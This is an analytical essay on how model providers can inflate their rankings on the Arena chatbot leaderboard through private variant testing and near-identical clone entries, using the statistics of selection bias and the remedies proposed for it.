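The audit doesn't justify using 27 as N in the best-of-N calculation. Meta released two Llama 4 models together, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth. If some of the 27 were versions of Scout and others of Maverick, fewer than 27 were candidates for the published Maverick, and the benefit of choosing among them was smaller too.

The variants probably didn't get equal numbers of votes. The ten that appeared least often account for only 7 percent of the answers that identified a Meta variant on the main leaderboard. That share is rough because errors in the script lost some answers. Some of these variants may have been removed from the site long before their scores settled, either because Meta withdrew them or because it was only checking that they worked.

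The scores are the most important missing information. Without them, nobody outside Meta and Arena can tell whether the 27 variants were near-copies whose scores differed only by noise or distinct candidates that voters clearly told apart. Outsiders also can't tell whether Meta chose by Arena score or by its own tests.

Singh and colleagues say in one place that the count covers January to March and in another that it covers only March. Meta was also preparing Llama 4 during this period, and the researchers suggest that they may have undercounted companies with fewer launches in those months. Meta's lead over Google, 27 to 10, is therefore a poor guide to which company usually tests more.

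Singh and colleagues suspect that the practice was older and more widespread. They point to one week in November 2024, when an experimental Gemini model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and another experimental Gemini model retook first place on the 21st. They argue that a company is unlikely to develop two leading models in a week unless it is testing several variants at once. That seems plausible, but the rankings show only that Google had more than one good candidate ready, which is normal near the end of development.

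Some evidence also suggests that a provider didn't need dozens of variants to reach the top. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3 both reached first place on March 4, 2025, during the audit, which found only two private OpenAI variants and one from xAI on the main leaderboard. The script may have missed others, but if the counts are roughly right, both companies reached first place mainly by having strong models.

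### Who knew that private testing was possible

Singh and colleagues object to unequal access to private testing as much as to the testing itself. They call the arrangement an "unstated policy" that favored a few providers, and say they discovered it almost by accident. After Cohere submitted its open-weight model Aya Expanse in October 2024, its researchers noticed that the model appeared in fewer battles than proprietary ones. When they asked the organizers about this in November, they learned that some providers were privately testing several variants.

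The researchers also found no private variants from academic laboratories, and concluded that only certain providers knew about the option. This conclusion is the weaker part of their case, because a university group that trains one or two models a year has little to test and might not have used the option even if invited. The audit also assigned no private variants to Anthropic, Mistral or DeepSeek, which all had several public models on the site, but it did find one from Reka, a small startup. The providers therefore don't seem to divide simply into favored large companies and everyone else. Some of the 14 unidentified models may have come from the companies that appear to have none.

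Arena rejected the charge. It replied that its policy on evaluating unreleased models had been public since March 1, 2024, and that any provider could submit as many public and private variants as it liked, as long as Arena had the capacity. Larger laboratories submitted more because they developed more. Cohere itself, Arena added, had tested nine pre-release models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. (Singh and colleagues list six, but Arena's count covers a longer period.)

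The nine Cohere models are good evidence that a company that knew about private testing and asked for it could test many models. They are not much evidence about companies that didn't know, because Cohere began testing only after making its own inquiries. Arena partly conceded that its earlier text had not made the option clear when it promised, in the same reply, that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all providers may test multiple variants before release. The sentence now appears in LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*.

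Arena is right that it had a public rule for testing unreleased models, but a provider reading it might not have realized that it could test ten models at once. Companies in regular contact with Arena were more likely to find out. That advantage is unfair even if nobody intended it, but this is a milder charge than the deliberate favoritism that "preferred providers" suggests. Singh and colleagues don't describe a case in which Arena turned down a provider's request for private tests.

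According to The Decoder, Arena wrote on X that it tried to satisfy every request for testing "within our capacity." When requests exceed capacity, Arena has to decide whose models go first. It didn't explain in its reply how it made those decisions, so an equal right to apply could still have produced unequal results.

In its first response to the paper, Arena wrote that it had designed its policy to stop providers from "just reporting the highest score they received during testing", since it published a score only for the model a provider released. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, was disappointed that this answer skipped the part of the criticism that interested him most. Providers can still use the best-of-N strategy under the policy, which only prevents them from advertising the score of a variant they have abandoned. It failed to prevent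 even that in the Maverick case, when Meta advertised the score of a model it hadn't released.

Both sides had something at stake. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked for Cohere or its research division, and Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard. A ninth worked at the Allen Institute for AI, which also enters models. Singh and colleagues disclosed Cohere's submissions and said their frustration with one of them had prompted the study. These interests are a reason to be careful with their interpretation, particularly where they attribute motives to Arena. They matter less for the counts, which rest on a published list that Arena could have corrected from the real records.

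### What a high rank is worth

When a company launches a model, it especially wants a number that everyone understands, such as a high Arena ranking. Meta had particular reason to want one. The Verge, citing a report in The Information, wrote that the company had repeatedly postponed Llama 4 because the model fell short of internal expectations, which were especially high after the Chinese startup DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model. Second place on Arena suggested that Meta had caught up with the best closed models. Willison, who follows model releases professionally, said the ranking had really impressed him.

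Investors were also judging billions of dollars of investment by Arena scores, according to Willison. TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* described the site as influencing funding, launches and publicity. A provider that can gain a few places by testing more variants will therefore probably do so if the rules permit it, especially if it suspects its competitors already are.

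Arena has since become a large business, and its customers include the companies it ranks. In September 2025 it began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives model developers and other companies detailed analyses based on its users' judgments (Constantin, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, 2026). The investment firm Felicis, which owns part of Arena, says that the world's leading model developers use it. In June 2026 Arena's chief executive announced that annualized revenue, the recent rate of sales projected over a full year, had passed $100 million (Angelopoulos, *$100M in eight months*). It had been $30 million in January, when the company raised money at a valuation of $1.7 billion. In October 2026 Arena raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion (HedgeCo.Net, *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

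Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors, reports that Arena's revenue rises with the number of evaluation campaigns, battles, votes and prompts that a customer runs. A laboratory that has Arena compare ten candidate models will presumably pay more than one that has it compare two. Arena therefore has a financial reason to welcome heavy testing, and a strict limit on variants could reduce its revenue if it also covered paid evaluations.

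The paid service can't explain how Arena treated providers in early 2025, because it didn't exist yet. But the company was already attracting investors. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Arena's valuation had tripled in about eight months, which puts the earlier valuation at around May 2025, within weeks of the dispute.

TechCrunch quotes Arena's founders as saying that it has "structural neutrality". Arena has a commercial reason to be neutral, since laboratories and businesses would have little reason to pay for its judgments if they stopped believing them. None of these reports alleges that a customer has bought a better rank. The more realistic concern is that Arena sets the limits on private testing while earning money from the companies that test the most.

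## Disclosure rules, limits and fresh votes against selective reporting

Before publishing their audit, Singh and colleagues sent Arena five recommendations. Two deal directly with private testing: Arena should permanently publish the score of every variant that enters the site and limit how many variants each provider can test. Arena has adopted neither. Instead, it labels scores from private tests as preliminary until new votes come in. Some of these remedies address the luck in a published score and others address the advantage of having had many tries, so they aren't interchangeable.

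### Publishing every score

Readers cannot tell from a single published score how many variants a developer tested. If the developer publishes every variant's score, readers can estimate how much of the winner's lead was luck. Voting noise alone would spread the scores by a known amount, and real differences between variants would spread them further.

Suppose a provider tests ten variants with 3,000 votes each, and the winner scores 12 points above the average of the ten. Noise alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 6.3 points. If the scores actually have a standard deviation of 8 points, noise accounts for about 63 percent of the variance (6.3² out of 8²), so luck probably explains about the same share of the lead, or 7 to 8 points. If the standard deviation is 21 points and the winner is 32 points above the average, noise accounts for only 9 percent of the variance,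 and luck probably explains about 3 points of the lead. Someone who sees only the winner's score can't tell these two cases apart.

Readers who know how many variants were tested, even without their scores, can put an upper limit on how much luck should be expected to raise the best score. For ten variants with 3,000 votes each, that limit is about 10 points, reached if the variants are identical. Singh and colleagues ask for disclosure of both the scores and the number of variants, including the number for past launches.

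Disclosure wouldn't change the ranking. Only people who looked at the other models in the winner's family would know to discount its score, so disclosure wouldn't help buyers who read only the top line of the leaderboard.

In a 2025 post, *Hello from LMArena*, LMArena said it follows a narrower rule, publishing scores only for models that the public can use so that people can check the results themselves. That is a good reason to keep unreleased models out of the ranking, but a weaker one for withholding their scores. LMArena could list those scores beside the released model's, without ranks and under the models' anonymous labels. Singh and colleagues suggest releasing records each quarter of all models tested in the previous quarter. The delay would keep many launch plans secret until secrecy no longer mattered.

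### The precedent from drug trials

Selective reporting has also been a problem in medicine. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner and colleagues compared journal articles with the files of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews drugs before they go on sale in the United States. Drug companies had registered 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the agency. The FDA judged 38 of them positive, and journals published 37 of those. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were not published, 11 were published in articles that presented the result as positive, and three were published as negative.

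In the journals, 48 of 51 trials (94 percent) appeared positive, compared with 51 percent of the trials in the FDA's files. The drugs' effect also looked about a third larger in the published trials than in the complete set.

Medicine counters selective reporting mainly through registration. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish a trial unless its organizers entered it in a public registry before enrolling the first patient. Registration lets other researchers see that a trial took place and ask what happened to it, though it doesn't force anyone to publish a disappointing result.

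This would be easier for Arena than it was for medicine, because Arena already gives each private variant its own label and collects the votes itself, so no provider could fail to register a test. Arena, like the FDA, holds the complete record, so it would only need to publish it.

All the trials of one antidepressant tested the same drug, so the unpublished failures were direct evidence about the product on sale, and a fair estimate of its effect would include them with the successes. A provider's unpublished variants, however, are usually different models, so averaging their scores with the winner's would be wrong unless all the variants were identical. The scores still help a reader judge how much luck affected the choice of winner.

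### A cap on variants

Singh and colleagues give three variants per provider as an example of a reasonable limit. With 3,000 votes each, the best of three identical variants gains about 5 points from luck, compared with 14 for the best of 50. With 1,000 votes each, the best of three gains about 9 points and the best of 50 about 25.

A cap also removes real gains. If the true strengths of a family's variants have a spread of 20 points, the best of ten variants leads the family average by about 32 points and the best of three by about 18, and most of either lead is a real preference among voters. A cap would therefore often give Arena's users a somewhat weaker model than the provider could have offered.

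In exchange, competition between providers becomes more even. With ten variants, a family 20 points weaker than its rival had a 69 percent chance of beating the rival's single entry; with three, it would have about a 46 percent chance.

How well a cap works depends on what it counts. Singh and colleagues describe it in one place as a limit on variants tested at the same time and in another as a limit on variants per model launch. A provider could satisfy the first version by testing 27 variants in nine rounds of three, so it would mostly just slow the provider down. A limit per launch is stricter, but someone has to decide which variants belong to which launch.

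Singh and colleagues want the limit to apply to the provider as a whole, because Arena can't verify the type or size of a model that runs on the provider's own servers. This would disadvantage companies with several product lines. During the audit, Google was testing closed Gemini models and at least one open-weight Gemma model, and it would have had to divide three places between them.

Arena's policy as of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, limits the total share of answers that private variants can supply. Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20 percent of battles must be between public models only, so private variants can supply at most 40 percent of all answers. Beyond a general reference to the system's constraints, the policy doesn't limit how much of that 40 percent one provider can supply.

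### How fast fresh votes remove luck

Fresh votes are those that users cast after the provider has chosen its variant. The choice did not depend on them, so they are as likely to underrate that variant as to overrate it.

Suppose that a score based on n old votes is too high by b points on average, and that m fresh votes then come in. The combined score is roughly an average in which the old votes have a weight of n/(n + m). The fresh votes add no bias of their own, which leaves

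remaining bias = b × n/(n + m)

The formula is approximate because a Bradley-Terry fit isn't exactly an average and because Arena gives rare pairings extra weight.

For the best of 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, the bias b is about 14 points. After 2,000 fresh votes, it falls to 14 × 3,000/5,000, or about 8 points. If Arena discards the 3,000 old votes, the bias is zero from the start, but the score is noisier at first because it rests on fewer votes.

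| Fresh votes | Luck remaining if old votes stay | Standard error of fresh votes alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 8 points | 8 points |
| 3,000 | 7 points | 6 points |
| 10,000 | 3 points | 3 points |
| 20,000 | 2 points | 2 points |
| 50,000 | 1 point | 2 points |

Arena wrote in its reply to the audit that selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as fresh feedback arrives. It does eventually vanish, but halving it takes as many fresh votes as there were old ones. After 2,000 fresh votes, 8 points remain, which near the top of the leaderboard make a difference of two or three places. That figure assumes fifty identical variants, which is an extreme case. If the variants' true strengths have a spread of 20 points, luck accounts for about 4 points at first and less than 3 after 2,000 fresh votes.

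Discarding the old votes doesn't always make the score more accurate. With 3,000 old votes and 2,000 fresh ones, the combined score of a winner chosen from 50 identical variants is typically off by about 9 points, and a score from the fresh votes alone by about 8. If the provider chose from only ten variants, the typical error is 7 points for the combined score and 8 for the fresh votes. Discarding is still fairer, because the noise in fresh votes hurts each provider as often as it helps, while selection bias always favors providers that tested more. Arena could keep the old votes for the first weeks and drop them once it had enough new ones, which would avoid most of the extra noise.

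Hays and colleagues endorse private testing if the platform collects fresh data when a model is released and excludes private-test data from the ranking. They argue that providers then can't benefit from noise in their private tests, because a variant that scored well by luck before release starts again with no votes. They also see a use for private tests, since a provider with only a few models can learn which is best from far fewer votes than a full leaderboard needs.

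Their argument applies only to luck in private tests. A provider would still gain by finding the variant that voters really prefer, which Arena considers a service rather than a fault. The provider could also publicly release several near-copies, and each would get its own fresh count. But counting only fresh votes would make it pointless to test one model and release another, because votes on the first could no longer raise the second's score.

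Fresh prompts are not a substitute for fresh votes. *Hello from LMArena* states that about 70 percent of each month's prompts are new, so a provider can't prepare a model for them, however many variants it runs. New prompts make it hard for a model to memorize the test, but a provider can still choose a variant that happened to receive generous votes, because a variant can score well by chance on prompts it has never seen.

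### What Arena promised and what it now requires

Providers have been able to withdraw unreleased models since LMSYS (2024) published its original rules for private tests. Arena announced changes in 2025, first after the Llama 4 launch and then in its reply to Singh and colleagues. The table compares its 2025 commitments with its April 2026 policy.

| Subject | Arena's 2025 commitments | Policy of April 30, 2026 |
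|---|---|---|
| Scores from private tests | "Provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes, if more than ten models were in parallel tests | "Preliminary" until there are "enough fresh votes", however many models the provider tested |
| Multiple variants | An explicit statement that every provider may test them | Included, with no number |
| Withdrawing an unreleased model | Still possible | Still possible |
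| Match between tested and released model | Clearer rules after the Llama 4 launch | Written confirmation for early releases, and removal if the two differ |
| Vote data | All votes behind the public leaderboard, from July 2025 | "A fraction" of the data from the site |
| Retired models | A clear record of which ones have left battles | A public list |

The preliminary label now covers more models than Arena first proposed. The 2025 plan would have exempted a provider with ten private variants. By the audit's counts for the main leaderboard, the rule would have applied to Meta, which had 27, but not to Google, which had ten. Dropping the threshold was an improvement, because the best of ten identical variants with 2,000 votes each gains about 12 points from luck.

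Dropping the figure of 2,000 fresh votes was unhelpful, because readers can no longer tell what the end of the preliminary period means. The old figure was too low, though, if earlier votes stayed in the pool. In the worst case above, the model would have lost its preliminary label while luck still inflated its score by 8 points.

The most important question about these rules is whether votes from before a model's release still count in the long run. They probably do, though Arena doesn't say so directly. Its policy lets it list a newly released model based on those votes, so they count at first. When Arena introduced the preliminary label in its *Leaderboard Changelog* on September 18, 2025, it explained that scores may shift as new prompts and votes come in. No entry from then until late October 2026 announces a general rule for dropping the old votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical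 note on the audit, describes selection bias as fading with continual testing, which makes sense only if the old votes remain.

On July 12, 2026, Arena recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards, using only votes from July 1 onward. It gave no reason in the changelog. The cutoff wasn't the release date, because the model had been on most of those leaderboards since June 10. The case suggests that whether Arena discards early votes depends more on policy than on technical difficulty.

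An early score can be skewed by who voted as well as by luck. Arena listed OpenAI's image generator gpt-image-2 on April 21, 2026, and two weeks later updated the model's score to reflect what Arena called its "full user base", which suggests that the first score came from a narrower group of voters. Waiting for fresh votes helps with both problems.

The rule on matching models responds to the Llama 4 case. A provider can now list a model up to two weeks before its general release if it publicly commits to a release and confirms in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. But the policy doesn't mention written confirmation for a model that goes straight from anonymous testing to an ordinary release, even though votes from the anonymous test can count toward that model's first score.

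In April 2026 Arena also allowed providers of public models to choose a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. A system prompt can make answers longer, friendlier or more heavily formatted without changing the model. Another version of the policy omits this permission. That version is undated but probably later, because it also covers a mode for AI agents. It limits the leaderboard to globally available models from their original developers, but it still allows multiple variants and still gives no figure for "enough fresh votes".

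Arena's refusal to pause or end a test applies only to public models, so a provider can still test several unreleased models and leave the disappointing results unpublished. Singh and colleagues wanted to stop this practice most.

Outsiders who had every vote and its date could calculate a score from fresh votes alone. In mid-2025 LMArena promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard, with model names, so that anyone could reproduce it. The 2026 policy refers only to a fraction of the site's data. That fraction might include every vote, since conversations make up much of the data, but Arena no longer promises to share them all.

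### The Ladder, a leaderboard for repeated attempts

Machine learning competitions had to deal with repeated attempts long before Arena existed. On Kaggle, which hosts such contests, teams predict hidden labels, such as the quality of a photo, and can try again after seeing their score on a public leaderboard. Kaggle bases the final ranking on labels it didn't use for the public scores. These held-out labels serve the same purpose as fresh votes. In one photo contest, 3,600 labels determined the public ranking and another 8,400 determined the final one.

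The public ranking remains open to abuse while the contest runs. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that needs no predictive model. The attacker uploads many sets of random guesses at the hidden yes-or-no labels, keeps the sets that get more than half right, and combines them by majority vote on each label. The combined set also tends to get more than half right because each set in it does.

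Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 4,000 public labels and 8,000 others. On a leaderboard that worked like Kaggle's, the attacker seemed to improve with every batch of guesses, but its accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed at chance.

Their alternative, the Ladder, publishes a new score only for a clear improvement. It works as follows:

1. The organizer chooses a step size, scores a team's first submission, and publishes that score rounded to the nearest step.
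2. When a later submission beats the team's published score by more than one step, the organizer publishes the new score, again rounded.
3. When it doesn't, the organizer shows the old score again and reveals nothing about the new submission.

Suppose the step is 0.01 and a team's first submission has an error rate of 0.302, which the leaderboard shows as 0.30. The second submission, at 0.296, improves by less than the step, so the leaderboard still shows 0.30. The third, at 0.283, improves by more than the step, and the leaderboard shows 0.28. The team never sees the small fluctuations, so it can't learn from them.

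Blum and Hardt also give a version of the Ladder that sets the step automatically, at about one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. It showed only a small bias under their attack. They prove that the Ladder's error after k submissions, scored on n labels, grows no faster than (log k/n)^(1/3), while Kaggle's can grow as √(k/n). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies Kaggle's possible error by ten but raises the upper limit on the Ladder's error by about 26 percent.

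On 1,785 real submissions to the photo contest, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's, with a few swaps in the top ten that weren't statistically significant. Teams in that contest hadn't exploited the leaderboard much, so the result is better evidence that the Ladder does no harm than that it helps.

The Ladder would do less for Arena. It protects a fixed set of labels that every submission reuses, whereas each variant on Arena gets its own votes, so one variant's luck doesn't carry over to the next. The Ladder also can't prevent the bias that comes from picking the best of many scores. Blum and Hardt prove that no method can guarantee an error much below √(log k/n) for k submissions scored on n labels, even if a team prepares all the submissions in advance. Arena's formula for selection bias has the same form, with variants in place of submissions and battles in place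 of labels.

On Arena's scale, two identical variants with 3,000 votes each differ by about 9 points by chance, so a Ladder might use 9 points as its step. After 50 identical variants, the score it displayed would be within about 9 points of the highest. The highest score is on average 14 points too high, so the displayed score would still be at least 5 points too high through luck. Fresh votes avoid this limit because they add data that wasn't available when the variant was chosen.

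The simplest form of the Ladder also assumes that each team has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the data needed to keep the error within a given limit grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. The organizer of a leaderboard like Arena would have to link every anonymous label to its provider or use Blum and Hardt's more cautious version, which runs a separate Ladder for each rank.

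### Correcting the winner's score

A platform that can't wait for fresh votes can try to correct the old score. The crudest correction needs only the number of variants. The platform widens the usual 95 percent intervals so that there should be a 95 percent chance that every variant's true score falls within its interval. For 27 variants with 1,000 votes each, the margin grows from about ±22 points to about ±34. The winner's score doesn't change, but its interval no longer overstates the score's precision.

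*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) corrects the estimate as well. It covers choices among policies, such as job training programs that researchers rank by their estimated effect on earnings. Governments tend to pick programs whose estimates are too high, which statisticians call the winner's curse.

In the simplest case, where the estimates are independent, the correction uses the fact that the winner had to beat the runner-up. The winner's score is therefore a draw from a bell curve cut off below the runner-up's score. The method finds the true strength that would make the winner's actual score the median of this truncated curve. The resulting estimate is median-unbiased: it is as likely to be too low as too high.

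The correction is large when the top scores are close. The identical copies that Cohere entered finished 17 points apart, each with a standard error of 11 points, and the method lowers the winner's score by only about 1 point. If they had finished 5.5 points apart, it would lower the score by about 12 points, to well below the runner-up's. Estimates this sensitive to the gap are awkward to publish. Andrews and colleagues also offer hybrid procedures, which combine this approach with wider conventional intervals and perform better if the results need to be valid only on average across possible winners.

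No correction can make the winner's average error exactly zero. *Bayesian methods to overcome the winner's curse in genetic studies* (2009) cites a proof for medical trials that once researchers have used a sample to choose treatment A over treatment B, no estimate from that sample is unbiased for A. Fresh data allows an unbiased estimate. Statisticians with a fixed amount of data can imitate fresh data by using one part to choose and the rest to measure, but this may lead them to choose a worse candidate, as *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) points out. Arena doesn't face that trade-off, because users keep voting after the provider has chosen.

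Someone who only wants to pick the best model may not need to correct the scores if every candidate has been treated the same way. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compared estimates for experiments with two options and found that the uncorrected ones consistently led to the best choices, even though they overstated the winner's value. On Arena, however, one entry may be the best of 27 attempts while another is a provider's only attempt. Their scores are then inflated by different amounts, and comparing them without a correction favors the provider that tested more.

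Some inflation would remain even if private testing ended. Andrews, Bowen and colleagues (2022) note in *Inference for Losers* that in any league table based on estimates, scores near the top tend to be too high and those near the bottom too low. Arena could correct for this because every score in the public table is visible. Private testing adds further selection, which outsiders can't correct for because they don't know how many scores the provider chose from.

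Suppose a model appears with a score of 1,450 after 3,000 votes. If its provider tested nothing else, the score needs no correction for private testing. If the model was the best of ten identical variants, a fair estimate is 1,440, and if it was the best of 50, about 1,436. The winner's votes can look the same in all three cases, so readers can't tell from them how many other variants lost.

LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*, an anniversary post from 2025, reported more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models. The average, less than one private test per public model, is of no use for correcting a particular model's score, because the audit by Singh and colleagues showed that a few companies did most of the private testing. An even spread would have implied almost no selection bias.

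## Entering near-identical models in the public ranking

Even if Arena published the score of every private variant, a provider could still get extra chances at first place by listing several near-identical models in the public ranking. Each would collect its own votes and have its own public score, so a careful reader might notice the resemblance and average the scores. But the copy with the luckiest votes would still rank highest of the group, and the provider could advertise that copy's place.

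Elections have a version of this problem, because candidates can also have near-doubles. Voting theorists have been designing rules against it since the 1980s.

### Clones in elections

*Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) begins with Tideman running for class treasurer at age 12 against a girl named Michelle. He made a quick calculation and nominated Michelle's best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11.

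Tideman calls a group of candidates clones if no voter ranks a candidate from outside the group between two of them or tied with any of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if deleting one clone from the ballot never changes whether a member of its group wins or which outsiders win.

In the class election, the two friends hurt each other by splitting the vote. Under the Borda count, which gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked lower on each ballot, a clone can instead help the candidate it copies. Suppose three of five voters prefer B to A, so B wins by 3 points to 2. A's supporters then nominate A2, whom every voter ranks just below A. B now gets two points from each of its three supporters, for a total of 6. A gets one point from each of those three voters and two from each of the other two, so it wins with 7 points, although no voter has changed their preference between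 A and B.

Arena's method is closely related to the Borda count. A basic Bradley-Terry fit matches each model's expected wins to its actual wins, so if every pair has been compared equally often, models with more wins get higher strengths and the ranking is the same as under the Borda count. Hays and colleagues include a proof of this, and note that it can fail when some pairs are compared more often than others, as they are on Arena.

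Some voting rules are independent of clones. One is the alternative vote, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers those ballots. But this rule can reject a candidate who would beat every other one head to head, so Tideman proposed ranked pairs, which takes the head-to-head results in order of margin, largest first, and builds a ranking that respects each result unless it contradicts the larger ones. Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule*, added a tie-breaking method that made the rule independent of clones in the few cases where it had not been. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, interpret independence of clones as a measure of how well a rule resists manipulation by candidates.

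Switching Arena to ranked pairs would not solve its clone problem. Tideman's criterion applies to candidates that are next to each other on every ballot. Arena's voters see only two answers at a time, and a limited number of votes can separate identical models in the ranking. Four other models ranked between Cohere's two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, so the ranking did not show that they were clones.

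### An extra chance for each copy

Hays and colleagues study a setting in which random variation in the votes is the only source of ranking error. Each provider has a fixed set of distinct models and decides how many copies of each to enter. The platform can't tell which entries are copies. Every pair of entries gets the same number of votes, and the chance of each result follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so with unlimited votes the ranking would be correct.

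These assumptions favor Arena. Clones can also distort a Bradley-Terry fit when people have different tastes. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) shows this for the data used to train models. Hays and colleagues leave that problem out and still find that developers benefit from entering clones.

A new copy has two effects. Its own votes give the provider another chance at a lucky score, which Hays and colleagues call the lottery-ticket effect. The copy's battles against other models also slightly change all the fitted scores, which they call the new-competitor effect. This second effect can help or hurt the provider, but it is usually small because the Bradley-Terry fit accounts for each opponent's strength. A model that loses to a strong newcomer as often as expected keeps roughly the same score.

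Suppose ten providers each enter one equally strong model, so each has a 10 percent chance of first place. If one provider instead enters k copies of its model, it has k of the k + 9 entries, and its chance becomes k/(k + 9).

| Copies entered by one provider | Its chance of first place | Chance of each other provider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 18% | 9% |
| 3 | 25% | 8% |
| 5 | 36% | 7% |
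| 10 | 53% | 5% |
| 20 | 69% | 3% |

Five copies give a chance of 5/14, or about 36 percent. In this example, the number of votes doesn't affect the chance, because the models are equally strong and more votes reduce the random error in all their scores by the same amount.

The example also shows that changing how votes are counted can't fully solve the problem. Because the 14 entries are equally strong, any rule that uses only the votes and treats all entries alike, including ranked pairs, must give each the same 1 in 14 chance. To do better, a platform needs information beyond the votes, such as which entries belong to the same provider.

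If all ten providers entered five copies, each would be back at 10 percent, but the ranking would be less reliable. With the same total number of votes, each entry would get a fifth as many, and its standard error would be 2.2 times as large. If the models differed in quality, this extra noise would make a weaker one more likely to win.

### When cloning pays

The main theorem in the paper by Hays and colleagues gives general conditions under which another copy of a model raises the provider's expected payoff. Some set of lists must make up at least a share ε of the provider's total payoff. On each of those lists, the model must have at least a probability δ of coming first, and the other providers together must also have at least a probability δ of coming first. For any fixed ε and δ, the result holds once the board has enough models and enough votes per pair.

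The two conditions on δ exclude models with no real chance of winning and models that are certain to win. The condition on ε excludes the case where the copy helps the provider on a list that hardly matters to it, while the new-competitor effect hurts the provider on one that does matter.

The theorem requires many votes to keep the new-competitor effect small. Luck matters less as votes accumulate, but first place must still be uncertain after all of them. With a large number of votes, the theorem therefore applies only to models very close in strength to their rivals.

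One step in the proof overstates the gain from entering a second copy. It assumes that two copies are no more likely to both outscore all their rivals than if their results were independent. In the example with ten providers, each copy outscores all nine rivals 10 percent of the time, so under that assumption two copies would win at least 19 percent of the time between them. The correct figure is 2/11, or 18.2 percent, because both copies benefit when the nine rivals are unlucky and so tend to succeed together. The conclusion still holds in this example, since 18.2 percent is well above 10, and it should hold more widely, because a second copy will sometimes win when the first doesn't.

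### Adding a weaker model to help a stronger one

In the five-voter Borda example, A2 helped A without luck because it reliably lost to A and was a stronger opponent for B. The same can happen on a leaderboard when results don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) call this strategic nomination in *Leaderboard Hacking*. They tested it on a public set of more than 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. For each model, they looked for the other model whose copies would help it most, added up to ten copies with the same battle results, and recalculated the ranking.

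The largest gain was 15 places, for a model that rose from 19th to 4th. Most gains were between one and seven places, and the average was 2.74. The easiest models to move were those just below a cluster of models with slightly higher scores.

These gains are probably larger than ten real copies would achieve. Fleisig and colleagues duplicated the recorded battles, so any luck in the original results was repeated ten times. Real copies would collect their own votes, and much of that luck would cancel out. The dataset averages fewer than 70 votes per pair of models, which leaves a lot of room for luck in the original results.

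Arena's policy is to list only a developer's own models on the leaderboard, which blocks the most obvious version of the tactic, entering many copies of a competitor's model. A provider could still enter weaker models of its own, and Arena's written rules don't limit how many similar public models it may list.

As a defense, Fleisig and colleagues tried giving less weight to wins by low-ranked models. They ranked the models by head-to-head results and counted a win by the model in place r as 1/r of a win. This cut the largest gain from strategic nomination from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. The weighting also doesn't reduce the lottery-ticket effect, since ten equal models would still have equal chances.

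### How many places a clone gained in simulations

Hays and colleagues estimated how much luck alone could improve a model's rank on a real leaderboard. They used a snapshot of Arena's largest boards from January 1, 2026, treating every listed model as distinct and its published score as its true strength. For each model, they added one to five clones and simulated votes for every pair of entries, using the board's average number of votes per pair. They then refitted the scores and recorded the best rank among the model and its clones.

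Some models rose seven or more places with a single clone, and further clones added somewhat smaller gains. The largest gains were on the boards for coding, expert questions and multi-turn conversations, where one clone could raise a model about eight places on average. Gains were much smaller on the main text board.

The three boards with the largest gains had fewer than 30 votes per pair. On a board of 300 models, 30 votes per pair means about 9,000 votes for each model and a standard error of about 3.7 points. One clone then raises the expected best score by about 2 points. With five votes per pair, the standard error is 9 points and one clone raises the expected best score by about 5. Gains of this size can move a model up several places in the middle of a long list, where several models can have nearly the same score.

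A board's newest models can be more exposed than its average vote count suggests. On November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) had more than 9.2 million votes on 427 models in its text ranking, or about 100 votes per pair and 43,000 per model. On Arena's overall board in late 2026, the leading model had 4,273 votes, while one a few places down had more than 84,000. For a model with 4,273 votes, one clone is worth about 3 points, compared with a gap of 4 points between first and second place.

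The best and worst models gained little in the simulation. Scores are usually further apart at the ends of a ranking, so a few extra points move a model past fewer rivals. The best models also have little room to rise, since a model that never ranks below third without clones can gain at most two places.

The paper's theory assigns value only to first place on a list, so a model that climbs from 60th to 52nd gains nothing unless it comes first on a narrower list, such as the one for cheap models. The simulation counts places gained anywhere on the board, so it shows that the ranking is easy to disturb but doesn't measure how much providers would profit under the paper's assumptions.

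The simulation uses published scores, which contain noise that tends to spread them out more than the models' true strengths. Real models are therefore probably closer together, so a clone could pass more of them than the simulation shows. But the simulation also ignores the confidence intervals that Arena publishes, from which a careful reader would see that most of these changes in rank mean little.

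### You-Rank-We-Rank

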